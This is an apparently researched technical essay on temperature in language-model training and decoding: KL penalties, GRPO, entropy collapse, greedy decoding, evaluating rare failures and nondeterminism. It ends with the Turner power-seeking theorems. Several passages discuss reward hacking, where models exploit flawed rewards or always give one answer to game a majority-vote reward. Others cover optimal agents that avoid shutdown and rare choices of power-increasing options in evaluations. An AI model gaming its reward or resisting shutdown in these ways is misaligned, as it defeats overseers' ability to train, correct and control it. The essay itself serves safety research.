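The formula for the optimum gives C a high probability at low T whether or not the model has ever sampled it. But training can only reinforce answers that the model samples. If the model answers this prompt 8 times in each of 100 rounds of training, and its policy does not change, there is an 8 per cent chance that C appears at least once.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm, samples several answers to each prompt. It calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the group contains only A and B, all rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no training signal. Until C is sampled, the policy can therefore stay at 70 and 30 per cent even at T = 0.05, where the optimal policy chooses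 C 69 per cent of the time.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes what T means. If a group contains one C and seven other answers with equal rewards, C has the same advantage whether its reward is higher by 0.5 or by 0.01. A developer using GRPO therefore cannot find the crossover temperature by putting the original rewards into the formula.

### Trading entropy for accuracy

Concentrating on a few answers too early can also stop a model from finding better ones. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. By default, they used no penalty for departing from the reference policy. The average entropy of the models' token choices fell sharply at first, then kept falling towards zero. The first 200 of 2,400 updates accounted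 for 73 per cent of the entropy loss and 76 per cent of the accuracy gain.

They found that accuracy R on test problems closely followed the entropy H:

R = −a exp(H) + b,

with constants a and b fitted for each model and type of problem. At zero entropy, the formula gives a ceiling of b − a. A model with entropy H can therefore improve by at most a(exp(H) − 1). For example, if a is 0.2 and the entropy has fallen to 0.05, only about one percentage point remains. For one family of models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

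The ceiling applies only to training that does nothing to preserve entropy. Cui and colleagues reached higher accuracy by changing the algorithm, and they acknowledge that other researchers have seen different patterns with other models and data.

These changes follow from an approximation for how entropy evolves. Under the natural policy gradient, entropy falls at a rate proportional to the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage. It therefore falls when likely tokens have high advantages and rises when unlikely tokens do. A small number of tokens account for most of the effect. At the start of training one model, the average covariance was 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 for the top 0.02 per cent.

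Cui and colleagues' most successful method applied a KL penalty only to the tokens with the highest covariance. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6 to 40.6 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter model. The penalty measures how far the model has moved from the version that generated the latest answers, not from a fixed reference policy. It slows some changes but does not pull the model back to where it started, so the closed-form optimum above does not apply.

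More conventional methods worked less well. An entropy bonus had little effect with a coefficient of 0.001 or less and made entropy explode at 0.01. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not improve accuracy over other methods. A KL penalty towards the reference policy also stabilised entropy but reduced accuracy.

As the weight on the KL penalty goes to zero, the optimal policy approaches a limit that has zero entropy only if a single answer is best. With no penalty at all, every mixture of correct answers is optimal, and which one the model learns depends on the training method.

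Low entropy can have other drawbacks. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that models that lose more entropy tend to be worse calibrated, meaning their confidence is a poorer guide to their accuracy. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a capped entropy term to each token's advantage to encourage longer, more exploratory reasoning.

*SAGE* (ICML 2026) keeps the KL penalty but changes the reference policy to favour less common lines of reasoning at points where several look plausible. Because the reference policy determines the proportions in the limit, this can change the mix of correct answers even at very low T. *Forty Shades of Blue* (ICML 2026) trains one model to respond differently to a set of numbered labels, so users can get varied answers by changing the label.

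### How much of the penalty developers still use

Published methods for training models to reason often weaken or drop the KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the developers of the language models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 removed it, while those of Kimi K2 kept it. Li and colleagues (November 2026) say that training often uses little or no penalty. The penalty remains standard when the reward comes from a model of human preferences, and DPO includes it implicitly.

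*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares GRPO without a KL penalty to versions with coefficients of 0.001 (a documented default) and 0.1. The penalty in this test was meant to make the trained model work better with the original one. The smaller coefficient preserved accuracy but did not achieve this, and the larger one reduced accuracy by more than five percentage points.

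The closed-form optimum gives no reason to expect such a large loss. If the reference policy solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, the optimal policy at T = 0.1 solves it 99.5 per cent of the time. The loss therefore probably comes from how the penalty affects training or how well the model generalises to new problems.

A KL penalty can also keep updates stable when an algorithm reuses the same data several times. In small experiments with GRPO in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the penalty had a coefficient of 0.04 and measured departure from the policy that had generated the latest data. Without it, GRPO's error increased during training when the reward was rare and came only at the end of an episode.

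Some developers periodically replace the reference policy with the current one, because the penalty would otherwise grow until it outweighed the reward. This also lowers the effective temperature. If training reaches the optimum in each phase, the policy after k phases is proportional to

π₀(y) exp(k r(y)/T),

which is the original optimum at temperature T/k. In the three-answer example with T = 0.2, C would have a probability of only 0.1 per cent after the first phase, but 69 per cent after the fourth.

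### Whether the penalty guards against a flawed reward

Suppose the prompt has a fourth answer, D, which is worthless but receives a reward of 1.2 because of a flaw in the reward model. The reference policy produces D once in a billion attempts. The other three rewards are accurate.

| T | Probability of C | Probability of D | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 0.0001% | 0.51 |
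| 0.05 | 69% | 0.04% | 0.84 |
| 0.03 | 99% | 0.8% | 0.99 |
| 0.02 | 82% | 18% | 0.82 |
| 0.015 | 14% | 86% | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 99.98% | 0.0002 |

Here the penalty works well at moderate temperatures. Between about T = 0.017 and T = 0.054, C is more likely than D and more likely than A and B together. This range exists because the reference policy produces D much less often than C. If it produced D once in a million attempts, average quality would not exceed 0.63 at any temperature. Developers usually do not know which flawed answers exist or how likely they are, so they cannot calculate a safe temperature in advance.

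The KL penalty depends on how unlikely an answer was under the reference policy, not on how bad it is. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers models rewarded for agreeing with the majority of their own answers. Such a model can increase its reward by always giving the same final answer, right or wrong. If the reference policy gives that answer 1 per cent of the time, always giving it incurs a penalty of only about 4.6T, however long the reasoning before it. Changing the reasoning throughout would incur a penalty that grows with its length. The paper's method therefore excludes the answer tokens from both the reward signal and the KL penalty, so that the model has to learn through its reasoning.

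#### Errors with heavy tails

For some kinds of reward error, no penalty coefficient is large enough to stop the policy from exploiting the error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the sum of an answer's true value and an error. A quantity has a heavy tail if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential. The paper proves that if the reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If the true value does not have a heavy tail, these policies achieve hardly more true value than the reference policy.

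To see why, suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that produces them 1 per cent of the time raises the average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15. Errors above a million are far rarer, but a policy that produces them once in 100,000 answers achieves the same gain with a divergence of only 0.0003. If the error instead exceeded x with probability exp(−x), both policies would have a divergence of about 10.

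In the closed-form solution, Z is the average of exp(r/T) under the reference policy. A heavy-tailed reward makes Z infinite at every temperature, so no optimal policy exists. Kwa and colleagues note that many policies besides the family in their proof also score highly, and that the outcome would depend on the details of training.

A language model has finitely many answers of limited length, so its rewards cannot strictly have a heavy tail. Some rewards may still be large enough to have a similar effect, but not if a checker gives only 0 or 1. Even with such a checker, there can be answers like D, which have a modest but undeserved advantage.

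Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, one on random text and the other on both random text and answers from a chat model. The rewards mostly looked close to a normal distribution, which does not have a heavy tail, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1 per cent of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it does not rule out others with higher rewards.

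#### Errors without heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the optimal policy's average true value grows without limit as T falls if the error and the true value are independent, neither has a heavy tail, and the true value has no upper limit. The optimum exists at every temperature only if the tails are thinner than every exponential, as they are for a normal distribution. Suppose both are normal with mean zero under the reference policy, with a variance of 4 for the error and 1 for the true value. At temperature T, the optimal policy has an average true value of 1/T and an average error of 4/T. Most of the increase in reward is error, but lowering T always raises the average true value, so a strong penalty is unnecessary under these conditions.

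The result can fail if the error depends on the true value. Suppose only answers with a true value between −1 and 1 have an error, again with a variance of 4. The highest rewards then go to mediocre answers. The average true value is about 0.5 at T = 0.5 and stays below 1 however low T is. If the error were independent of the true value, the average at T = 0.5 would be 2.

Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence may explain why, in an earlier experiment by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, true quality eventually fell as a policy moved further from its reference. A penalty can help in such cases by stopping the policy before quality falls, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

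#### Checkers that accept wrong answers

If an automatic checker accepts a wrong answer, that answer gets the same reward as a correct one. The KL-penalised optimum then keeps the reference policy's odds between the two at every temperature, so changing the strength of the penalty does not change the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

Li and colleagues compared this prediction with unpenalised training, using a small model that learned 64 multiplication problems. The checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each problem. Before training, wrong answers made up about 13 per cent of accepted answers. After training, they made up 2.5 per cent if the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, and 16 per cent if it was the same for all of them. The 16 per cent figure had a standard error of 5 percentage points, so it does not show a clear increase. However,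 tripling the learning rate raised the share by about 60 points.

The difference arises because all the problems share the model's parameters. Training on a problem whose checker rejects a particular wrong answer makes the model less likely to give that answer on other problems, while training on one whose checker accepts it makes the model more likely to. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the share no longer depended on how many problems accepted the same wrong answer. They also found that two corrections to the checker that removed the same number of errors, but different ones, led to final accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart.

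## Generating text at temperature zero

Generating text with a language model involves a second temperature, T, which is separate from the coefficient on the KL penalty used in training. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the sampling software divides these scores by T before applying the softmax. At T = 1, tokens appear with the probabilities that the model learned. At other temperatures, the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1.

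As T goes to zero, the most likely token gets all the probability, unless several tie. "Temperature zero" usually means greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step. This does not always produce the most likely text, so a language model has two zero-temperature limits, one over individual tokens and one over whole texts.

### Tokens and whole texts

Suppose the first token is X with probability 0.6 and Y with probability 0.4. Three equally likely endings can follow X, so each of those texts has probability 0.2. Only one ending can follow Y, so that text has probability 0.4. Greedy decoding picks X first and produces a text half as likely as the one that starts with Y.

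One can also apply a temperature to whole texts by raising each complete text's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 0.5, both methods square the probabilities before rescaling. Squaring the token probabilities gives 0.36 for X and 0.16 for Y, so X comes first 69 per cent of the time. Squaring the whole-text probabilities gives 0.04 for each of the three texts that start with X and 0.16 for the one that starts with Y, so Y comes first 57 per cent of the time.

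| T | Starts with X: temperature applied to tokens | Starts with X: temperature applied to whole texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 0.3% |

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, give a similar example and prove that the two procedures differ in general. Token sampling adds up the probabilities of all the texts that could follow a token and then raises the sum to the power 1/T. Whole-text sampling raises each probability to that power first and then adds the results.

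Low-temperature token sampling differs from whole-text sampling in much the same way as the two kinds of softmax agent differ. If the reward for a text is its log-probability, the log-probability of a token is the soft maximum, at temperature 1, of the rewards that could follow it. Token sampling at a low temperature T therefore values each token as if the rest of the text will be sampled at temperature 1, although it will be sampled at T. Softmax over optimal values has the opposite error, because those values are calculated as if later choices had no randomness. Whole-text sampling uses the same T for both the values and the sampling, which makes it the soft-optimal policy with an entropy bonus.

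Whole-text sampling is much harder because the weight of each token depends on every possible continuation. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that no token-by-token approximation can match this sampling without information about whole sequences.

### When the likeliest text is empty

Translation systems often use beam search to find a likely text, extending several of the most likely partial texts at once. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) notes that this works well with a narrow beam, but that quality falls if the beam is too wide. A more thorough search for the most likely translation can therefore produce a worse one.

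Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, searched exhaustively for a model's most likely translation of each sentence. A partial translation can only become less likely as it grows, so they could discard it once its probability fell below that of the most likely complete translation found so far. This made exact search feasible for 2,169 English sentences. For 51.8 per cent of them, the model's most likely German translation was empty. Greedy decoding missed the most likely translation 73.6 per cent of the time but never returned an empty one. On a standard quality score, greedy decoding scored 29.3, a beam of ten 30.3 and exact search 2.1.

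The problem also appeared in later general-purpose models. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, ran an exact search on LLaMA-7B and found that the most likely answer was empty for 70.7 per cent of 1,000 prompts. The share was 16 per cent for Alpaca and 7.7 per cent for Guanaco, two versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Empty answers were most common for open-ended requests. When LLaMA's most likely answer was not empty, the prompt usually asked for a single fact.

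The most likely text can be bad even if a model's probabilities are exactly right. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a scientific paper with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, each with a tiny probability. Suppose one training example in a trillion is instead one of ten bad texts. Each bad text is then about 10¹⁷ times as likely as any good one. Sampling from the model would produce a bad text once in a trillion attempts, but an exact search for the most likely text would return one every time.

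Errors that can take many forms have the opposite effect. If a model misspells each word of a 100-word story with probability 0.1, its samples contain ten mistakes on average and only about one in 38,000 has none, even though the single most likely story has no mistakes.

Even when the most likely text is good, it is rarely typical of what a model writes. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) compares sampling to tossing a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. In 100 tosses, the most likely sequence is all heads. It is about 100 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with 70 heads, but there are so many sequences with 70 heads that all heads comes up only once in about 3 × 10¹⁵ attempts.

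### Sampling whole texts at a low temperature

Karan and Du aim to sample whole texts at T = 0.25, well above the limit of zero. This means raising each text's probability to the fourth power. Their algorithm writes a draft, picks a random position and rewrites everything after it. It then chooses randomly between the old and new versions, with odds that depend on how likely each is as a whole and how likely the rewriting step was to produce it. With enough repetitions, this converges to the intended distribution. In their experiments, it generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

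They compared the results with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm described earlier. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low-temperature token sampling | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
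| Low-temperature whole-text sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO, trained on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Whole-text sampling came close to GRPO without any training, but lowering the token temperature achieves most of the same gain with less computation. On MATH500, it accounts for 19 of the 25 points. Whole-text sampling easily beat GRPO with another model, Phi-3.5-mini, but this was a weak test because GRPO had hardly improved that model's mathematics and had made its programming worse.

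Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found a larger gap. On MATH500, whole-text sampling raised three models' scores by 2 to 4 points over token sampling at T = 0.6, and reinforcement learning raised them to about 10 points above whole-text sampling. On 60 harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 rounds of AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 10 per cent with token sampling, 12 per cent with whole-text sampling, 15 per cent with a single greedy run and 23 per cent after reinforcement learning.

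Unlike reinforcement learning, lowering the token temperature never changes which token is most likely. Zhang and colleagues generated text with the original model, but used the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed. These substitutions occurred at about 4 per cent of positions and recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain from training on 120 AIME problems.

It is also unclear whether these samplers work by reaching their target distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, examined several, including the method from *Power-SMC* (2026), which develops many drafts in parallel and runs 7 to 40 times faster than Karan and Du's algorithm. In one run with 64 drafts, the surviving drafts had only six distinct beginnings. A cruder method, which kept the 4 most likely of 16 drafts every 64 tokens, did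 almost as well on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, scoring 70.0 per cent against 70.6.

Talwar and colleagues then fine-tuned models to match the intended distribution more closely. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B did worse with this more accurate sampler than with a less accurate one, collapsing into very short answers, a milder form of the empty translations. The instruction-tuned version did not collapse, and it beat low-temperature token sampling by 3 points in mathematics and 6 in science. Phi-3.5-mini gained 2 points in mathematics and nothing in science.

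These mixed results make sense if a text's probability is only loosely related to whether it is correct. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, compared eight decoding methods on six benchmarks. Across the questions in a benchmark, likelier answers tended to be correct more often. Among different answers to the same question, probability and correctness had no consistent relationship, and changing a method's settings to produce likelier texts did not reliably raise accuracy. A model may assign higher probabilities to its answers on easier questions, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to a hard one.

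Sharpening can raise the average probability of a correct answer and still make majority voting less accurate. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, report that voting accuracy fell by up to 18.5 percentage points. For example, suppose the three texts that start with X all reach the correct answer, and the text that starts with Y reaches a wrong one. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts lowers the chance of a correct answer from 60 to 43 per cent, so a majority vote over many samples now picks the wrong answer. On a second problem, one correct text has probability 0.7 and three texts with different wrong answers have 0.1 each. Squaring raises the chance of a correct answer from 70 to 94 per cent, but majority voting already picked the correct answer. The average over the two problems rises from 65 to 69 per cent, while majority voting gets one right instead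 of two.

### What evaluation at temperature zero misses

Evaluators often use greedy decoding because it needs only one answer per prompt. That answer may be a poor guide to what users will see when answers are sampled. Suppose a model reveals dangerous information in one of every 100,000 sampled answers. If its greedy answer doesn't contain that information, evaluators will never find it at temperature zero, however often they repeat the test. In a million sampled answers, it should appear about ten times.

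Sampling during the evaluation helps only if there are enough samples. If the behaviour occurs in one answer in 100,000, a thousand answers have about a 1 per cent chance of including it, and a 95 per cent chance requires about 300,000 answers. The sampling temperature also has to match the one that users get. If the behaviour depends on a single token with probability 0.00001 at T = 1, and one other token has nearly all the remaining probability, lowering T to 0.5 reduces the first token's probability to about one in ten billion.

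*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) finds that testing each prompt three times or fewer substantially underestimates the risk of failure, and reports harmful answers at every temperature tested. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports an average failure rate of about 5.5 per cent at T = 0 and finds that the rate rises with temperature. Greedy decoding therefore reveals the prompts for which a bad answer is the top choice, but it does not show how often the other prompts fail when users sample.

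Greedy decoding can also overstate or understate a model's capability. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tested whether Phi-4 could write tree-structured expressions as text and recover them. Accuracy was 35.7 per cent at T = 0, 30.7 per cent at T = 0.4 and 13.9 per cent at T = 1. It fell most for the most deeply nested expressions, as expected if each extra step is another chance to err.

The effect of temperature depends heavily on the model. In Talwar and colleagues' tests on MATH500, lowering T from 1 to 0.25 raised accuracy from 39 to 63 per cent for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 73 to 75 per cent for the instruction-tuned version. Lowering T removes less randomness from models that have already lost much of their entropy in training.

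Low temperatures can also trap a model in repetition. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) explains that each repetition of a phrase makes another one more likely. Once a repeated phrase becomes the top choice, greedy decoding has no randomness to break the loop.

#### Forecasting rare behaviours

Even large evaluations contain far fewer questions than users ask. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to extrapolate from an evaluation to this larger number of questions. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is a specific sentence, they can calculate p directly from the token probabilities, without waiting for the sentence to appear. They can therefore compare the risk of prompts that would all look safe under greedy decoding.

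The forecast concerns the riskiest prompts, for which Jones and colleagues found that −log p tends to fall as a power of the number of prompts. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has p = e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion, and the riskiest of 1,000 has p = e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts halves −log p, so the riskiest of 10,000 should have a p of about 0.7 per cent, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 8 per cent. In practice, the researchers fit the curve to the ten highest values in the evaluation set.

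They tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the prompts, gave forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time. Because small probabilities add up over many prompts, the total risk could be high even when no single prompt was very risky.

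Jones and colleagues assume that the evaluation prompts come from the same distribution as real ones. Attackers who adapt their prompts to the model would violate this assumption. The largest extrapolation the researchers could check was a factor of about a thousand, but deployed models may answer billions of questions.

A second experiment shows that greedy decoding does not remove rare behaviours from a deployed model, because rare prompts can still produce them without random sampling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under up to 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The researchers counted a system prompt as a failure if the model chose a misaligned option, such as one that increased its power, with probability above one half. With two options, greedy decoding would then choose that option every time. The researchers used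 only evaluation sets with no such failures to forecast how common failures would be in the larger set, and their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about ten.

### Why temperature zero is often not deterministic

Greedy decoding involves no random choice, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He tested this by asking a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at T = 0. The test produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

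The differences start with rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A typical server gives exactly the same results if it processes exactly the same set of requests again. Horace He uses this to show that the main cause is not the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish their work, which many people blame.

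A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the server splits up long sums. The batch size varies with how busy the server is, which no individual user controls.

These rounding errors are tiny, but they can change which token is most likely when two tokens are nearly tied. If their probabilities are 0.400001 and 0.399999, a change in the sixth decimal place can reverse the greedy choice. At T = 1, the same change has almost no effect on how often each token appears. Once one token differs, the model continues from different text, and the answers can diverge further.

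He rewrote the relevant calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, this increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) still reports differences between runs at T = 0 and attributes them to rounding.

Repeating a test at T = 0 therefore does not replace sampling. Rounding can switch the model between tokens that are almost equally likely, but it will not make the model choose a token with a probability of 0.00001.

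Rounding also affects reinforcement learning, where one program usually generates the answers and another computes the updates. Their probabilities differ slightly, so the model learns from answers that a slightly different policy produced. In one experiment by He, the reward collapsed partway through training. It did not collapse when the training method corrected for the difference, or when the two programs gave identical results.

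### Which settings developers allow

Some developers now discourage or prevent users from lowering the temperature. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends the default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on difficult mathematics and reasoning. The software developer Vincent Schmalbach reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore the temperature, top-k and top-p settings, and that Google plans for future generations of models to reject requests that include them. Top-k restricts the choice to the k most likely tokens, and top-p restricts it to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability is at least p.

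Anthropic has moved in the same direction. For its Claude 4.5 models, it told developers to set temperature or top-p, but not both. Claude Opus 4.7 does not support temperature, top-p or top-k, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, ignores these settings for Opus 4.7. In a forum post, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a developer reports that values other than the defaults produce an error.

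Outside evaluators cannot choose greedy decoding for models like these, so they have to estimate failure rates from repeated samples at whatever setting the developer has fixed. They can still choose any temperature for open-weight models, which they can run on their own computers.

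## Power-seeking and the off switch: arguments made for exact maximisers

Two influential arguments in AI safety about whether an artificial agent would let people switch it off began as theorems about exact maximisers. The first is that most goals give an optimal agent a reason to keep its options open, and therefore to avoid shutdown. The second is that an agent that is unsure what people want has a reason to leave the decision to them.

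### Why most reward functions favour more options

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) fix an environment and ask what optimal policies do as the reward function varies. One of their examples is a simplified version of Pac-Man in which the player starts at a fork. Going left leads to a ghost, which ends the game, while going right leads to a second fork, where the player takes either a cherry or an apple before the game ends. Only the final outcome earns a reward, which need not resemble the game's usual score, and there is no discounting.

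Suppose the rewards for the three outcomes are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so an exact maximiser goes right for two thirds of reward functions.

The theorem does not assume any particular distribution. If a reward function makes the ghost strictly best, swapping the ghost's reward with the cherry's makes right strictly best. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so for any three rewards, at least as many of the ways of assigning them to the outcomes favour right as favour left. With rewards of 10, 5 and 0, four assignments favour right and two favour left. This is the sense in which Turner and colleagues use "most reward functions".

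In general, the theorem requires the futures available after one action to contain a copy of those available after the other. A future is a record of how often the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted. One set of futures contains a copy of another if swapping some pairs of states turns every future in the second set into a future in the first. The agent must also have no other way of reaching the states involved.

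Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments have such exact symmetries. Their results for agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time require less symmetry, because only the states where the agent ends up matter. Such agents tend not to end up in any given final state when others are available. Designers often model shutdown as a final state, so these agents tend to avoid it.

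They define a state's power as the average reward, across reward functions, that an optimal agent can get from that state, excluding the state's own reward. With uniform rewards, the ghost has a power of 1/2 and the second fork has a power of 2/3, because the higher of two draws averages 2/3. An action that leads to more power is not always the better choice. In one of their examples, an action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 instead of 2/3 but is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour for the others.

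### The same fork at positive temperature

The table shows how often two kinds of softmax agent go right, averaged over uniform rewards.

| T | Soft-optimal with entropy bonus | Softmax over optimal values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 0.1 | 66.7% | 65.4% |
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 57.4% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| 10 | 66.7% | 50.4% |

The soft-optimal agent reaches each outcome with probability proportional to exp(reward/T). All three rewards have the same distribution, so each outcome has an average probability of one third at every temperature. Softmax over optimal values compares the ghost with the better fruit. At high T the difference in value hardly affects the choice, so the agent goes in each direction about half the time.

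The average in the first column stays constant as temperature rises, but the agent's behaviour changes. At T = 0.01, the soft-optimal agent almost always goes right for two thirds of reward functions and almost always goes left for the rest. At T = 10, it goes right about two thirds of the time whatever the rewards are, because two of the three outcomes lie on the right.

With a KL penalty, the reference policy determines behaviour at high temperatures. If that policy goes left 99 per cent of the time, the soft-optimal agent's average probability of going right falls from two thirds at low temperature to 1 per cent at high temperature.

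Differences in power can also persist when choices are imperfect. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the results on power to policies that come within a fixed margin of the optimum. At the second fork, a softmax choice loses at most T log 2. The fork's power exceeds the ghost's by 1/6, so the fork's power must remain higher for any T below 0.24. In this example it remains higher at every T, because the agent always picks the better fruit more often than the worse one.

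### Retargetable decision rules

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace optimality with a weaker condition. They consider any rule that turns a setting, such as a reward function, into probabilities of outcomes. The rule is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if every setting that makes A more likely than B has n rearrangements that make B more likely than A, with no overlap between the results. At least n times as many rearrangements then favour B as favour A. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2 because the ghost can swap rewards with either fruit. If 500 outcomes lay on the right, at least 500 times as many rearrangements would favour right as left.

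The condition covers any decision rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes. Such rules include minimising utility, picking at random among all outcomes above a threshold, and Boltzmann rationality. When a Boltzmann-rational agent with T = 1 chooses among three outcomes with rewards of 10, 5 and 0, it avoids the ghost more than 99 per cent of the time in four of the six possible arrangements of the rewards, and 0.7 per cent of the time in the other two.

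This result concerns agents that choose among final outcomes, as the soft-optimal agent with an entropy bonus does in this example. Softmax over optimal values chooses a direction first, but it also favours right in four of the six arrangements, at every temperature. That count includes even slight preferences, and at T = 1,000 the softmax agent's probabilities are all within 0.3 percentage points of one half. The soft-optimal agent's preference is stronger at high temperatures. Above about T = 10.4, it goes right more often than left in all six arrangements, even when the ghost has the highest reward.

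The counting argument's prediction also depends on whether rewards are assigned to outcomes or to actions. Turner and Tadepalli imagine a player in the video game Montezuma's Revenge who has five actions and dies unless it climbs down a ladder. If rewards depend on where the player ends up, most reward functions favour the ladder, because most outcomes require survival. If rewards depend only on the first action, most reward functions favour one of the other four actions, and the player dies.

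Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable learning algorithms to be more retargetable. An algorithm that explores too little to find its way out of the game's first room will never learn to leave, whatever the rewards outside.

### When rewards tie

Turner and Tadepalli also conjecture that if a sequence of decision rules approaches a limit that tends to favour B, then, under mild conditions, the rules tend to favour B from some point on. The conditions must address ties. If the limiting rule strictly prefers one option for a given reward function, rules close enough to it prefer the same option, but if it is indifferent, rules close to it can favour either one.

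Ties have probability zero when rewards are uniformly distributed, but they are common when an automatic checker gives only 0 or 1. Suppose each outcome at the fork has a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. Right is strictly better for three of the eight reward functions, left is strictly better for one, and the two tie for the other four.

| Agent in the limit as T goes to zero | Goes right, uniform rewards | Goes right, rewards of 0 or 1 |
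|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal with entropy bonus | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Softmax over optimal values | 2/3 | 5/8 |
| Soft-optimal with KL penalty, uniform reference policy | 2/3 | 7/12 |
| Exact maximiser that goes left when indifferent | 2/3 | 3/8 |

All four agents are optimal in the limit, but the last goes left for most reward functions. This does not contradict the theorem of Turner and colleagues, which counts an action as optimal if any optimal policy takes it. By that measure, right is optimal for seven of the eight reward functions and left for five, since ties count for both. The theorem does not determine what an agent does when it is indifferent.

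### From reward functions to trained networks

A more basic objection is that developers choose a reward function for a purpose rather than drawing one at random, so its rearrangements are not equally likely, as Turner and colleagues note. A trained network may also fail to pursue its training reward in new situations.

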